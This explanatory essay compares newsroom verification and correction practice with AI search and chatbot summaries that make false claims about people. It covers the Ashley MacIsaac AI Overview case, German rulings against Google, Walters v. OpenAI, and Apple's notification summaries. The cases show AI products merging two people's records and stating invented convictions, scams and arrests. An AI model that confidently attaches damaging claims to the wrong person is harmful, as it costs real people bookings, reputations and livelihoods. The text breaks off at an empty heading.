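# Lessons from newsroom corrections for AI systems that publish claims about people

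## Newsroom corrections and AI summaries: the background

News organisations have long-standing rules for what they publish about people. Reporters check damaging claims before publication, editors attribute them to whoever made them, and the publisher prints a correction when one proves false. Companies that run search engines and chatbots now also show AI-written statements about people to large audiences, but they usually offer no public way to correct false ones. A *claim about a person* is a factual statement, true or false, about an identifiable person, such as "she has a conviction for fraud". The *subject* is the person the claim describes. An *AI summary* is text that an AI product writes from other sources and shows to readers.

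### The MacIsaac case

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac was due to play a concert on December 19, 2025, for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, Nova Scotia. Shortly before the date, the First Nation confronted MacIsaac with an AI Overview, the summary that Google's software writes and often places above ordinary search results. By MacIsaac's account, it listed convictions for offences including sexual assault and internet luring, and an entry on the national sex offender registry. These claims were false. The First Nation cancelled the concert, according to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025). It later apologised publicly, writing, "We deeply regret the harm this caused to your reputation and livelihood," Global News reported.

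MacIsaac said that the content came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Godin described that man as a Newfoundlander in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation*. This kind of error is *mistaken identity*, which means attaching true facts about one person or company to another, often one with a similar name. The articles may have been entirely accurate. A summary is *faithful* when its source supports it. The Overview was not faithful, because an article about one MacIsaac supports no claim about the other. A faithful summary can still be false if the article it summarizes is false.

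In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice for C$1.5 million. According to a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CKOM that May, the statement of claim alleged that Google knew or ought to have known that the feature could return untrue information, and that it had neither apologised nor made a "full and fair retraction". In December's coverage, however, MacIsaac said Google had apologised, and the conflict between the two accounts remains unresolved.

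The suit ended before any court tested its claims, so it settled no legal questions. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reported that a notice of discontinuance was filed on July 29. CBC's *Musician Ashley MacIsaac ends lawsuit over Google AI summary* (2026) also dated the notice to July. The notice included no reasons, as is normal, and neither MacIsaac nor Google answered the Canadian Press's questions. The First Nation's apology is still good evidence, independent of MacIsaac, that a false summary caused a musician to lose a booking.

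### How a newspaper story gets published and corrected

If a newspaper had made the same mistake, its story would have started with a source, perhaps a court record showing that a man named MacIsaac had a conviction. The court is responsible for the accuracy of its record, just as a human source is responsible for being honest in an interview. The reporter who turns the record into a story is responsible for making sure it refers to the right man, by comparing ages, addresses and middle names, and by calling the fiddler to ask.

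An editor reads the draft before publication and is expected to ask how the reporter knows the claims are true. Whoever approves the story is responsible for that decision. The newspaper company publishes the story under its own name and becomes answerable for it to readers, to the subject and potentially to a court.

When someone complains that a story about them is wrong, the paper's editor or standards desk decides whether the complaint is right. If the paper refuses to correct the story, an outside press body in some countries can review the complaint. An editor who accepts the complaint is responsible for publishing a *correction*, a labelled notice that a statement was wrong when published, together with the right information. Newsrooms distinguish this from an *update* (new information added to a statement that was right at the time), a *clarification* (a notice that an accurate statement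 could mislead) and a *retraction* (the publisher's withdrawal of a whole story, or its central claim, as unreliable).

Newsrooms commit to doing this, though they may not always do it. Even so, at every step the fiddler could find out whom to ask.

### How an AI summary reaches the reader

To get an AI summary, a reader types a question or a name. The product then retrieves web pages by searching an index for those that seem to match, which can include pages about someone else with a similar name. It generates the summary by passing text from those pages to a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Finally, it displays the result, often with links to the pages and a caution. Barrie 360, a Canadian local news site, noted that Google's caution, in small type at the bottom of the summary, is that "AI responses may include mistakes".

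Retrieval resembles a reporter's search through old clippings, and generation resembles drafting, but the process has no equivalent of phoning the subject or having an editor read the text before the public sees it. Companies can add automatic filters at that point, and they can decide which questions get a summary. Google switches AI Overviews off for some news queries, particularly on breaking stories, according to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the annual *Digital News Report* from the Reuters Institute, an Oxford research centre. This is the closest the process comes to an editorial decision, but it applies to categories of questions rather than individual summaries. It probably would not have protected MacIsaac, because a search for a musician's name is unlikely to count as breaking news.

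After an AI summary is displayed, the last two steps of the newspaper process are mostly missing. The subject can complain to the company, but the complaint need not lead to a public ruling or notice. Google spokesperson Wendy Manton said in December 2025 that the company uses cases of misread web content to improve its systems and may act under its policies. This commitment does not include deciding the subject's complaint or notifying people who read the false text.

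It is also harder to say who is responsible for an AI summary. The publishers of the original articles are responsible for those articles, which may contain no error. The company that produces the summary chose the index, the model and the page layout, but no named employee is responsible for any one sentence. MacIsaac argued that Google had published the statement itself, which remains an open legal question. The First Nation, which had only read the summary, publicly took responsibility for acting on it.

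### Four kinds of product

AI summaries come in four main forms, and a false claim about a person behaves differently in each.

| Product | What prompts it | What the text draws on | Who sees the same wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search answer | A search query | Several web pages | Perhaps others with the same query, for a time |
| Chatbot reply | A message in a conversation | Retrieved pages, the model's training, or both | Usually one user |
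| Notification | An incoming alert or story; the reader asks nothing | One or more alerts or articles | One phone's owner, or all subscribers if a publisher sends it |
| Digest of one article | A publisher's decision, or a reader's request | A single article | All readers, if the publisher stores the text |

A chatbot's claim can grow as a conversation continues. The Reuters Institute found that, across 45 markets, 42% of people who get news from chatbots ask follow-up questions, making this the most common way of using them for news. A notification, by contrast, is a line or two on a locked screen, and a reader who never opens the story sees nothing else.

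The digest, which summarizes a single article, is closest to ordinary publishing. In June 2026, The Online Citizen published *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* with three bullet points above the article, labelled "AI-Generated Summary". One bullet put chatbot use for news at 10%, which matches the Reuters Institute's figure, and readers could check all three against the text below. The BBC has piloted AI-assisted "at a glance" summaries, according to the Reuters Institute. Working from one article also removes the most obvious way to create a problem like MacIsaac's, which is to merge pages about two people, though a digest can still confuse two people in the same story.

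### How many people see them

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* found that 10% of people used a chatbot for news weekly in 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source of news. The full report surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Much of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe, while Press Gazette, a trade publication, reported no rise in the UK or the US.

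The British figure looks much higher. In September, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found in its *News Report 2026* (2026) that 21% of adults use AI tools for news. According to Ponsford (2026), in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, Ofcom interviewed 5,397 adults and asked about the past month, and the share reached 37% among people aged 25 to 34. Asking about a month catches more occasional users than asking about a week. Ofcom also words its survey to include news that people come across without looking for it. The two results are compatible, but they are not evidence of a trend, particularly as Ofcom had not asked the AI question before.

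Both numbers are probably too low for claims about people, because someone who looks up a performer before a concert would not think of that as using AI for news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a nine-country survey in which 57% of respondents had seen or engaged with AI-generated answers or summaries in search during the previous week. A fifth had seen a bullet-point AI news summary. In the six countries with earlier data, 9% used AI for news. The audience for an error like the one about MacIsaac is closer to the 57% than to the 9%.

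AI systems also produce a large volume of text. Gupta (2026), in *AI at work*, put ChatGPT alone at more than 900 million weekly users and roughly 2.5 billion prompts a day. The true rate of false and damaging claims about people is unknown, but if one prompt in a million produced one, ChatGPT would generate about 2,500 a day.

Readers could catch some of these errors by opening the sources. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from AI chatbots to the original news, compared with 19% for search. Most of that gap exists because few people use chatbots for news. The 4% works out to a little under half of the 9% who do in those markets, so more than half of chatbot news users do not regularly look at the source. The true share may be higher, because people may overstate how often they check. Many see little need to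 check. In the survey Simon described, 72% of those who used AI for news trusted the answers.

### One fixed text or many

The main difference between newspapers and AI summaries is that a newspaper publishes one version to everyone. The subject, the subject's lawyer and a rival reporter can all read the same sentence, and a correction can refer to it. Online articles are easier to alter, and some publishers make a *silent edit*, changing published text without telling readers. Even then, readers started with the same text, and an archived copy may reveal the change.

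An AI product may write a different text for each reader and keep no public copy. A digest that a publisher stores with its article is the exception. Manton called AI Overviews "dynamic and frequently changing", and by the time Search Engine Journal published *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*, the summary linking MacIsaac to crimes no longer appeared. Its disappearance did not alert people who had already read it, and an outsider cannot tell why it happened. Google may have fixed the fault, the search may have retrieved different pages that day, or the model may have generated different text from the same pages.

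This makes it harder to judge how well a company handles its errors. The *correction rate* is the share of confirmed errors that the publisher publicly corrects, and errors are hard to confirm when the only record is a screenshot. The *reach of a correction* is the share of the error's audience that later sees the correction. MacIsaac raised this concern when explaining a reluctance to reschedule the concert at once, saying "I don't think the proper information can be disseminated within a week," according to iNFOnews.ca.

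Unlike a printed page, an AI product can repeat a false claim in newly generated text after the company has said that it is fixed. This problem is called *recurrence*. If the articles about the other MacIsaac were accurate, their publishers have no reason to correct or remove them, so a system that matched them to the fiddler once could do so again.

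## Whether an AI summary is the company's own statement

A newspaper has to correct an error because it published the error, but whether an AI summary is the company's own statement is an open question. Google had something to correct if it published the claim that Ashley MacIsaac had criminal convictions, but if it only directed readers to other people's pages, it was closer to a newsagent, who isn't expected to print corrections.

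The argument for treating the company as a publisher is short:

1. Whoever composes a statement and displays it to readers answers for it.
2. A company that offers AI summaries composes and displays them.
3. So the company answers for its summaries.

The first premise is ordinary publishing practice, and companies mostly object to the second. They display the text, but they can say that the content comes from other people's pages and that no employee chooses the words. German courts have ruled on versions of this objection several times since 2025, with differing results.

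### The Munich case

The most detailed treatment of this question is LG München I (2026), which the Munich Regional Court I decided on May 28, 2026 (case number 26 O 869/26). Two related publishing companies asked for an injunction against Google. One runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and the other publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

On January 20, a search for the shop's name plus "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word Google's own autocomplete had suggested, produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to unrelated businesses, said they lured customers into subscription traps and changed names to avoid being traced, and told readers not to pay unjustified demands. A search six days later gave a similar answer. Both Overviews cited a law firm's article that was about another business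 and never mentioned the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they used. On February 10 a search still returned much the same text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later Overviews were different and included a note that readers should not confuse the shop with the dubious business.

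The court granted most of the injunction. Google may not repeat the listed claims in the form shown in the two Overviews, and each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for its managers. The order is not limited to Germany. Google argued that repetition was no longer a risk because machine learning had since revised the text. The court disagreed, because Google had not signed a binding undertaking and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again.

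### Why the court treated the text as Google's

The court first considered how the Overviews were written. They answered the query with a yes, sorted the material under headings that the sources did not use, and ended with advice, none of which a list of links does. The court held Google responsible for the results because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

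The court put more weight on a second finding, that the Overviews contained claims absent from all of the linked pages. No source connected the publishers to the other businesses or described the frequent name changes.

The third ground was that the publishers could not have won a case against the owners of the linked pages, who had not made the false claims. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, a company harmed by a less obvious falsehood would have no remedy against anyone.

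Google relied on two earlier decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, on search results and on autocomplete. These required a search company to act only once someone had told it of a violation, and for search results the violation had to be obvious. The Federal Court reasoned that people cannot use the internet without search engines, and that a search company has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists. The Munich court found that neither reason applied, because people can manage without AI Overviews and Google can compare an Overview with its sources without contacting anyone. The court left open whether Google must check a text before anyone complains, since the publishers had complained twice.

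Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, called the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The court classed the line about dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law protects strongly. Unusually, it then gave that protection less weight because an algorithm had produced the text and no person held the view. Google is therefore liable for the text as its own statement but gets less protection for it than a columnist would.

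The judgment's strongest support for the second premise is its finding about false claims that appear in none of the underlying pages, since those claims have no other author. That finding covers only unfaithful summaries. For faithful ones, the court relies mainly on wording and structure, which is a weaker basis.

The judgment is also provisional. It came from a first-instance court in urgent proceedings, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal. There appears to be no appeal ruling yet.

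### The Berlin ruling

Four days after the Munich judgment, the Berlin Regional Court II described the same product very differently. LG Berlin II (2026) concerned "scent twins", cheap perfumes that imitate branded ones. A perfume distributor objected that Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, a conversational search feature, named its brands when listing imitations. The court rejected the claim.

In the court's view, a reasonably attentive user sees that Google has only created a new format for search results, and expects a summary of other sites rather than material Google has created. The court also found that Google has no decisive influence on an answer's content, because that depends on what third parties have published.

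This was a trademark case, so it has limited bearing on false claims about people. Under European trademark law, the question is whether a company used a brand name in its own commercial communication. A newspaper that reviewed imitation perfumes would normally not be using the brands in that sense, but the review would still be the newspaper's statement. The distributor also said clearly that it was not accusing Google of ignoring a complaint. And the case did not depend on an invented claim, because the texts largely matched the search results shown below them, as the law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) pointed out.

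The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* described the Berlin ruling as the opposite of Munich's. SKW Schwarz argued that the two rulings need not conflict, because both depend on whether a text looks like a search result or like the provider's own statement. The further a summary moves from its sources, and the more it evaluates them, the more likely a court is to treat it as the provider's own statement.

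That reconciles the outcomes but not all of the reasoning. The Berlin court described users' expectations in general terms, adding that they would see the text as a digest even if the AI did not expressly refer to its source. The Munich court thought users get a complete answer and have no reason to look further. They cannot both be right about the same typical reader, and neither cited a survey of readers.

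The courts also meant different things by control. The Berlin court considered whether Google steers the content of a particular answer, while the Munich court considered who can change the system that writes the answers. The way newspapers are held responsible is closer to the Munich approach. A newspaper company is responsible for a story even if its directors never saw it, because the company runs the operation that produced it.

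### A second court sides with Munich

In September a regional court in Aachen followed the Munich court, in a case about a person rather than a company. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, by the German lawyer Pfitzer (2026), describes the case. It concerned a doctor who had until recently been a professor at a university hospital. On August 28 a colleague told the doctor what Google's AI Mode produced for the doctor's name and the German word for being suspended from work. The answer listed a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment cases, all of which involved a different former professor.

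The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on September 15 also failed. On September 24 the court prohibited all three versions of the text that the doctor had challenged (case number 8 O 268/26). The court relied expressly on the Munich reasoning that an AI search produces new statements, which the company can check against its sources.

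The Aachen court added that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, it would have learned that the claims were false. This is a doubtful test, since a language model may agree with an objection simply because someone raised it. Comparing the answer with its sources is a better check.

The Aachen order supports the Munich ruling, but only to a limited extent. It came in urgent proceedings, and the court relied partly on the fact that Google knew about the error and refused to act. The order is therefore little help in judging a company that has received no complaint. Pfitzer also mentions a comparable decision about Grok, X's chatbot.

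A Frankfurt court had considered a closely related question in September 2025, when plastic surgeons challenged an AI Overview about medical procedures. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reported that the surgeons lost because the text was not false when read in full, though the court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview. The case was based on competition law, according to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, so it helps businesses more than private individuals.

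### Links and disclaimers as a defence

Google's most sympathetic defence in Munich was that a sensible user can open the links in an Overview. Google also argued at the hearing that users know they should not trust AI text blindly. This defence has some merit. Newspapers rarely show readers the documents behind a story, whereas anyone who clicked on the law firm's article could have seen that it did not mention the publishers.

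The court answered with a rule from German press law about "front-page readers", who read a headline but not the article. A publisher is responsible for a headline that makes a complete claim, even if the article inside qualifies it. The court found that the Overviews also made complete claims and gave no hint that they might be unreliable. It added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

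The Reuters Institute's click-through figures support the court's view, since most people who get news from chatbots do not regularly open the sources. Google also encourages some trust in its Overviews. In response to the ruling, a spokesperson told the broadcaster DW that the company invests heavily in their quality.

It is less clear how much an explicit warning would have helped Google. PPC Land reported that Google also relied on a label marking the text as AI-generated, but the judgment records only the arguments about links and about what users generally know. A prominent warning would have weakened the finding that nothing hinted at unreliability, but it would not have answered the court's broader point that whoever makes a statement is not normally excused because readers could disprove it with further research.

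In May 2025, a trial court in the US state of Georgia gave warnings much more weight in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrote that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters had no part in that lawsuit. Riehl soon established that the claim was false and never published it.

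The court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed a message during the exchange that it could not open the link to the lawsuit, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and Riehl knew from experience that its output could be fabricated. Second, the court found no fault, because Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it knew the claim was false. Third, Walters had suffered no harm that the law could compensate.

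Much of the difference from the Munich case comes from the remedies sought. The German publishers wanted Google to stop, which a German court can order without finding fault. Walters wanted damages, which required proof of fault. The readers also differed. Riehl had several warnings and the means to check, while the First Nation that cancelled MacIsaac's concert believed what it read. *Walters* is therefore weak authority for the idea that a general caution protects a company whenever a reader believes its summary. It is also a single trial court's decision and does not bind other courts.

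A general disclaimer is also weak because it applies equally to every sentence, true or false, and so gives readers no reason to doubt one claim more than another. A newspaper that printed "this paper may contain mistakes" on every page would still have to correct its mistakes. A specific warning is more useful. If a summary includes a note that the AI could not open the court record, readers know which claim to check.

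### Section 230 in the United States

American companies may have a defence that does not depend on readers. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The protection does not cover information that the service created or developed, even in part.

Ordinary search results are usually safe under this rule. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued Google over a search snippet that ran together two neighbouring entries in a list of court cases. Words about indecency with a child, from one entry, appeared just before the man's name, from the next. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, which had only excerpted another site's text.

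An AI Overview that turned the same two entries into the sentence "O'Kroley was convicted of indecency" would be a harder case. The company could argue that its software is still condensing other people's material, much as it does for a snippet. O'Kroley could reply that the sentence is new and that the company's software wrote it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have said they do not think it covers generative AI, but their view does not bind judges.

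The question is unsettled, and the Georgia court decided *Walters* without ruling on it. PPC Land describes two other US suits, both against Google. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued over an invented claim that an attorney general was taking it to court, and the activist Robby Starbuck sought $15 million over false AI-generated statements.

The statute's wording suggests that immunity is most plausible for a summary that stays close to its source and least plausible for one that invents a claim. SKW Schwarz distinguished the two German rulings in roughly the same way.

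### Three hard cases

The courts in Munich and Aachen did not treat the user as the author of the answer, even though both searches asked for something damaging. The Munich search included the word "scam", and the Aachen search included the word for suspension. The Munich court noted that the dispute was about Google's answer, not the question. This seems right for leading questions, because a person who asks what crimes someone committed does not know the answer, and the software supplies it.

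A fake news story that a user asks a chatbot to write, in which a neighbour is a thief, is different because the user, besides starting the exchange, supplies the claim. The user knows the accusation is invented, so the story does not mislead that user. If the user then posts the story, the user is its publisher.

When a summary is faithful to a false article, two of the Munich court's three reasons no longer apply, because the claim does appear in a source and the subject can sue that source's publisher. Only the point about Google's own wording remains. The court did apply that point to complaints that might have come from customer reviews, writing that Google had turned them into its own statements and that anonymous reviews did not show the complaints were true. English and American libel law similarly holds people liable for repeating a libel, with exceptions such as fair reports of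 court proceedings. It is unclear whether these rules would cover a summary that names the article and stays close to its wording.

The question is easier for newsrooms. When a news agency corrects a story, the papers that ran their own version are expected to correct theirs too, even if they did nothing wrong, because their readers still have the false version. An AI company is in the same position once it learns that an article its AI summarized was wrong.

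*Only one person saw the answer.* In English and American libel law, telling one person other than the subject counts as publication, and in *Walters* only Riehl received the false summary. The small audience mostly affects the harm, and therefore the damages. It also affects how the company should correct the claim. A public notice could spread the claim further, so a message to the one person who read it would do more good. The company still made the statement, but its duty is closer to that of someone who gave a bad reference by phone than to that of a newspaper.

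### The duty to correct when nobody can sue

A duty to publish a correction is separate from a court ruling against a company, and newsrooms accept that duty in many cases where no lawsuit is possible. Under the code of the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, journalists should "acknowledge mistakes and correct them promptly and prominently". The code does not limit this to mistakes that harmed someone. In 2014 The New York Times corrected an 1853 article that had misspelled the name of Solomon Northup, the author of *Twelve Years a Slave*.

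By that standard, some statements that courts did not act against would still have needed attention. Walters lost because the law required fault and harm, but an editor who had printed the embezzlement claim would have corrected it because it was false. In Munich, the publishers could not get the court to stop the claim that they worked with a certain debt collection company. The court did not think the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was untrue. A standards editor would have tried to find out whether it was true.

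Conversely, winning in court does not produce a correction. The Munich injunction forbids Google to repeat the claims but does not require it to tell anyone who read the Overviews in January or February that the claims were wrong. German law offers a separate claim for a retraction, which Pfitzer lists among the options for people in this position, but the publishers had asked only for the repetition to stop.

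An AI company could therefore accept a newsroom's duty to correct errors while contesting its legal liability. Its lawyers might worry that a correction would look like an admission, but the law sometimes rewards corrections. In Georgia, someone who wants punitive damages for libel must first ask the publisher for a correction or retraction, and Walters had never asked. A company can also correct a claim without settling whether its software "spoke". It only has to accept that it showed readers a false statement about someone and can tell them so.

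## Verification: checking a damaging claim before it is published

A company that takes responsibility for its AI summaries would want to stop false claims before readers see them. Newsrooms try to do this through *verification*, which means using evidence to establish, before publication, that a claim is true of the person it names.

Verification is a stricter test than faithfulness, which only requires a summary to match its source. To verify a summary, an editor must also find out whether the source is right and whether it is about the same person as the summary. Software can compare two texts at little expense, so AI companies will find faithfulness much easier to automate than verification.

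### What newsrooms require

Reuters' *Standards & Values*, the international news agency's rulebook, says reporters should cross-check information wherever possible, preferably with two or more sources, and try to disprove a story as well as prove it. Reuters runs news from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases and with special authorisation.

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, has a firmer rule. Under the section on anonymous sources in *The Associated Press Statement of News Values and Principles* (2006), a story needs more than one source, and editors should hold it while reporters look for another. One source is enough only in rare cases, when an authoritative figure gives so much detail that nobody could doubt it. Before repeating another outlet's anonymously sourced story, AP reporters must try to get the information on the record, or at least confirm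 it through their own sources. This rule is particularly relevant to AI summaries, which consist almost entirely of other people's reporting.

*British Broadcasting Corporation*, a summary of the broadcaster's policies by the news consortium The Trust Project, says the BBC's director of editorial policy rules on serious allegations from anonymous sources. The director considers the public interest, the source's credibility and whether anyone has sought a response.

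A second source helps only if its information is independent of the first source's. Two newspapers that copied the same agency story count as one source. For a criminal allegation, the best second source is usually a court document, because it records the exact charge and the outcome. An arrest, a charge and a conviction are different facts, and Reuters tells its journalists not to present charges as a sign of guilt.

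A court document that matches the name of the person in a story may still be about someone else. Careful reporters compare the defendant's age, address and middle name with what they know about the person. This seems to be more a habit than a written rule, and there is little evidence on how consistently reporters do it. In *Reality Winner*, a 2017 thread on a mailing list about language, Dave Wilton wrote that journalists often use middle names to distinguish people charged with crimes from their namesakes, and Jim Parish replied by asking for data.

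The last check is to ask the subject to respond. AP reporters must make "significant efforts" to reach anyone a story may portray negatively and allow a reasonable time for a reply. If they fail, they must explain in the story what they tried. Under the fairness rules of Ofcom (2017), which also cover BBC programmes, British broadcasters should normally give anyone accused of wrongdoing or incompetence in a programme a timely chance to respond. A broadcaster that skips this step breaches the rules only if the result is unfair to the subject.

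Asking the subject for comment is fair, and it also finds errors, because the subject knows things that aren't in any document. One call to Ashley MacIsaac would have raised the possibility that the convictions belonged to another man. But the subject does not get a veto, because guilty people also deny things. Reuters, for example, does not let sources vet its stories.

Newsrooms sometimes publish claims without checking them. In 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer carried a summer reading list that attributed mostly nonexistent books to real authors. Reilly reports in *More than 2 years after ChatGPT, newsrooms still struggle with AI’s shortcomings* that a writer working for an outside supplier had produced the list with ChatGPT and not checked it. Amanda Barrett, AP's vice president of standards, told Reilly that the agency treats anything gathered with AI tools as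 unvetted source material, which reporters must verify. AI search products show the public the kind of text that AP requires its reporters to verify.

### How true facts about two people become one false claim

Mistaken identity caused the errors in the MacIsaac summary and the Aachen doctor's case, and much of the error in the Munich case, where the cited article was about another business. Forrester (2026) calls this "entity conflation" in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*.

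In an invented example, two women are called Anna Berg. One is a dentist in Leeds, and the other is a bookkeeper in Bristol with a conviction for fraud. A patient searches for "Anna Berg dentist".

1. The search index returns pages that match the query. The dental clinic's site comes first, but a Bristol newspaper's court report also appears because it contains the full name.
2. The software cuts the pages into passages and gives the language model those that look most relevant. The passage from the court report contains the sentence for fraud. The defendant's age, job and town are in an earlier passage, which the model never receives.
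3. The model writes one smooth answer: "Anna Berg is a dentist in Leeds. In 2019 she received a suspended sentence for fraud."
4. An automatic checker compares each sentence with the page it cites. The clinic's site supports the first. The court report appears to support the second, because an Anna Berg did receive that sentence. Both pass.

The mistake is in the word "she", which refers to the dentist in the answer but is ambiguous when the checker processes the sentence alone. A better checker would first rewrite the second sentence to stand by itself, as "Anna Berg, the Leeds dentist, received a suspended sentence for fraud", which the court report does not support.

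Not every checking system has a separate step for working out whom a pronoun refers to. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, built a system modelled on journalists' use of several sources. One language model splits a summary into separate claims. Two models from other companies then compare each claim with the original article, Wikipedia and the open web, and the system rewrites claims that the evidence contradicts. Xie and Ni report that this made summaries more accurate. They left out the pronoun step because most claims in their test material were clear without it. That material was news summaries with small changes to the wording, which are a different problem from merging two people's lives.

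More sources may not help Anna Berg either. If five newspapers covered the Bristol trial, a search for her name plus "fraud" will return five reports that seem to confirm the claim. Corroboration is useful only after someone has established that the sources and the claim are about the same person.

### Apple's notification summaries

Apple Intelligence, the AI software on recent iPhones, can condense several notifications from one news app into a single line. In December 2024 it condensed a group of BBC alerts into a line beginning "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the suspect in the shooting of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had not shot himself. The line appeared under the BBC's name on an unknown number of phones, according to TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Falsely Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself*. The BBC complained to Apple, and a BBC spokesperson said audiences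 must be able to trust "any information or journalism published in our name".

Willison (2024), a software developer's blog, recorded a second error. A language model summarized a New York Times alert about an International Criminal Court arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, as "Netanyahu arrested". Willison concluded that it is irresponsible to leave headline summaries to a language model without human review.

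Both summaries named the right person, so an identity check would not have caught the errors. Comparing the summaries with the original alerts could have, for example by showing that a warrant had been reported as an arrest. Apple's errors were therefore simpler than the one about MacIsaac, and a product needs separate protection against each kind.

Apple turned off the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* reported that they returned that July in a test version of iOS 26, the iPhone's operating system. They reached all users with the full release in September. Anyone who turns them on for news now sees a red warning that summarization may change a headline's meaning, followed by the words "Verify information." Users can report a bad summary to Apple, according to 9to5Mac, and a footer on each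 summary attributes it to Apple Intelligence.

Apple also said it had improved the summaries, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence will summarize news again in iOS 26*. About a month after the release, 9to5Mac thought they were performing better but noted that Apple had explained little about what it had changed. Apple appears not to have withdrawn the summaries again since then, or to have published an error rate. The footer is an improvement because readers can now see that the BBC did not write the line. The warning is less useful because readers would have to open every story to verify its summary, which the feature is meant to save them from doing.

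### Checks an AI product could make

Before the software links anyone to a crime, an illness or misconduct, it would run an identity match, the closest equivalent to a reporter's comparison of ages and addresses. A reasonable rule would require that at least two details besides the name, such as town and employer, agree and that none conflict. The software would have to read the whole page for these details, not only the passage it plans to summarize. The dentist and the bookkeeper would fail this test immediately. If someone searches for a name alone, the software could list the people who share it and ask which one the reader means.

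The product could also require stronger evidence for damaging claims than for harmless ones. Getting a musician's birthplace wrong does little harm, so one decent source is enough. Before stating that someone was convicted, the product might require a court record or two reports from newsrooms that each did their own reporting. It would also have to check its legal wording against the sources, so that "charged" does not become "convicted", and look for a later acquittal or successful appeal. For a claim about an illness, it would naturally require a public statement by the subject or someone authorised to speak for them.

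If a claim fails these checks, the product can leave it out and answer the rest of the question. Newsrooms also withhold some claims even when they are true. AP (2021) announced that it would stop naming people charged with minor crimes, because such stories can remain linked to them online for years. Nieman Lab (2021) described press codes in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden that encourage journalists to protect the identities of suspects and even convicted people, though each outlet decides case by case.

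A refusal such as "I can't discuss Anna Berg's criminal record" implies that she has one. It would be safer not to mention a criminal record, or to give the same reply about everyone, including people with no record.

The way a developer builds a model strongly affects how readily the model declines to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess on factual questions they cannot answer correctly, and the rates vary widely between leading models.

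Leading models therefore do not have to guess often. Developers can reward a model in training for admitting that it does not know, or penalise wrong answers more heavily than missing ones.

These rates are limited evidence about damaging claims. The test covers general knowledge, and a model that wrongly merges two people may have no sign that it is guessing. The rate also ignores correct answers that a cautious model withholds, so a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%.

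### What a screening rule would cost

Any screening rule will miss some false claims and block some true ones. Eileen O'Reilly, head of standards at the American news site Axios, says in CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) that in tests the site's in-house editing tool has missed some errors and flagged some correct statements as wrong.

Suppose a product drafts 100,000 summaries that each link a named person to a crime, an illness or misconduct, and 2% of those claims are false, which leaves 2,000 false claims and 98,000 true ones. A moderate rule blocks 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. A strict rule blocks 98% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones. These rates are invented.

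| | No rule | Moderate rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims shown (misses) | 2,000 | 200 | 40 |
| True claims blocked (false alarms) | 0 | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| Share of shown claims that are false | 1 in 50 | About 1 in 470 | About 1 in 1,960 |

The moderate rule blocks most of the false claims, but nearly three-quarters of the claims it blocks are true. The strict rule blocks another 160 false claims and another 14,700 true ones, or about 92 true claims for each false one.

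Whether the strict rule is worthwhile depends on whom the claims are about. If 10% of claims about private people with common names are false, the strict rule blocks only about 17 more true claims for each extra false one it stops. If 0.2% of claims about well-documented public officials are false, it blocks about 940. These figures assume that the rules work equally well for both groups, which is unlikely, but the difference is a good reason to be stricter about private people.

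A slower check could also clear many of the true drafts among the 6,700 that the moderate rule blocks. If a human reviewer needed ten minutes for each blocked draft, the work would take about 1,100 hours. That would require about 140 people working eight-hour days if the 100,000 drafts are one day's output, and far fewer if they are a month's.

### Asking for comment at scale

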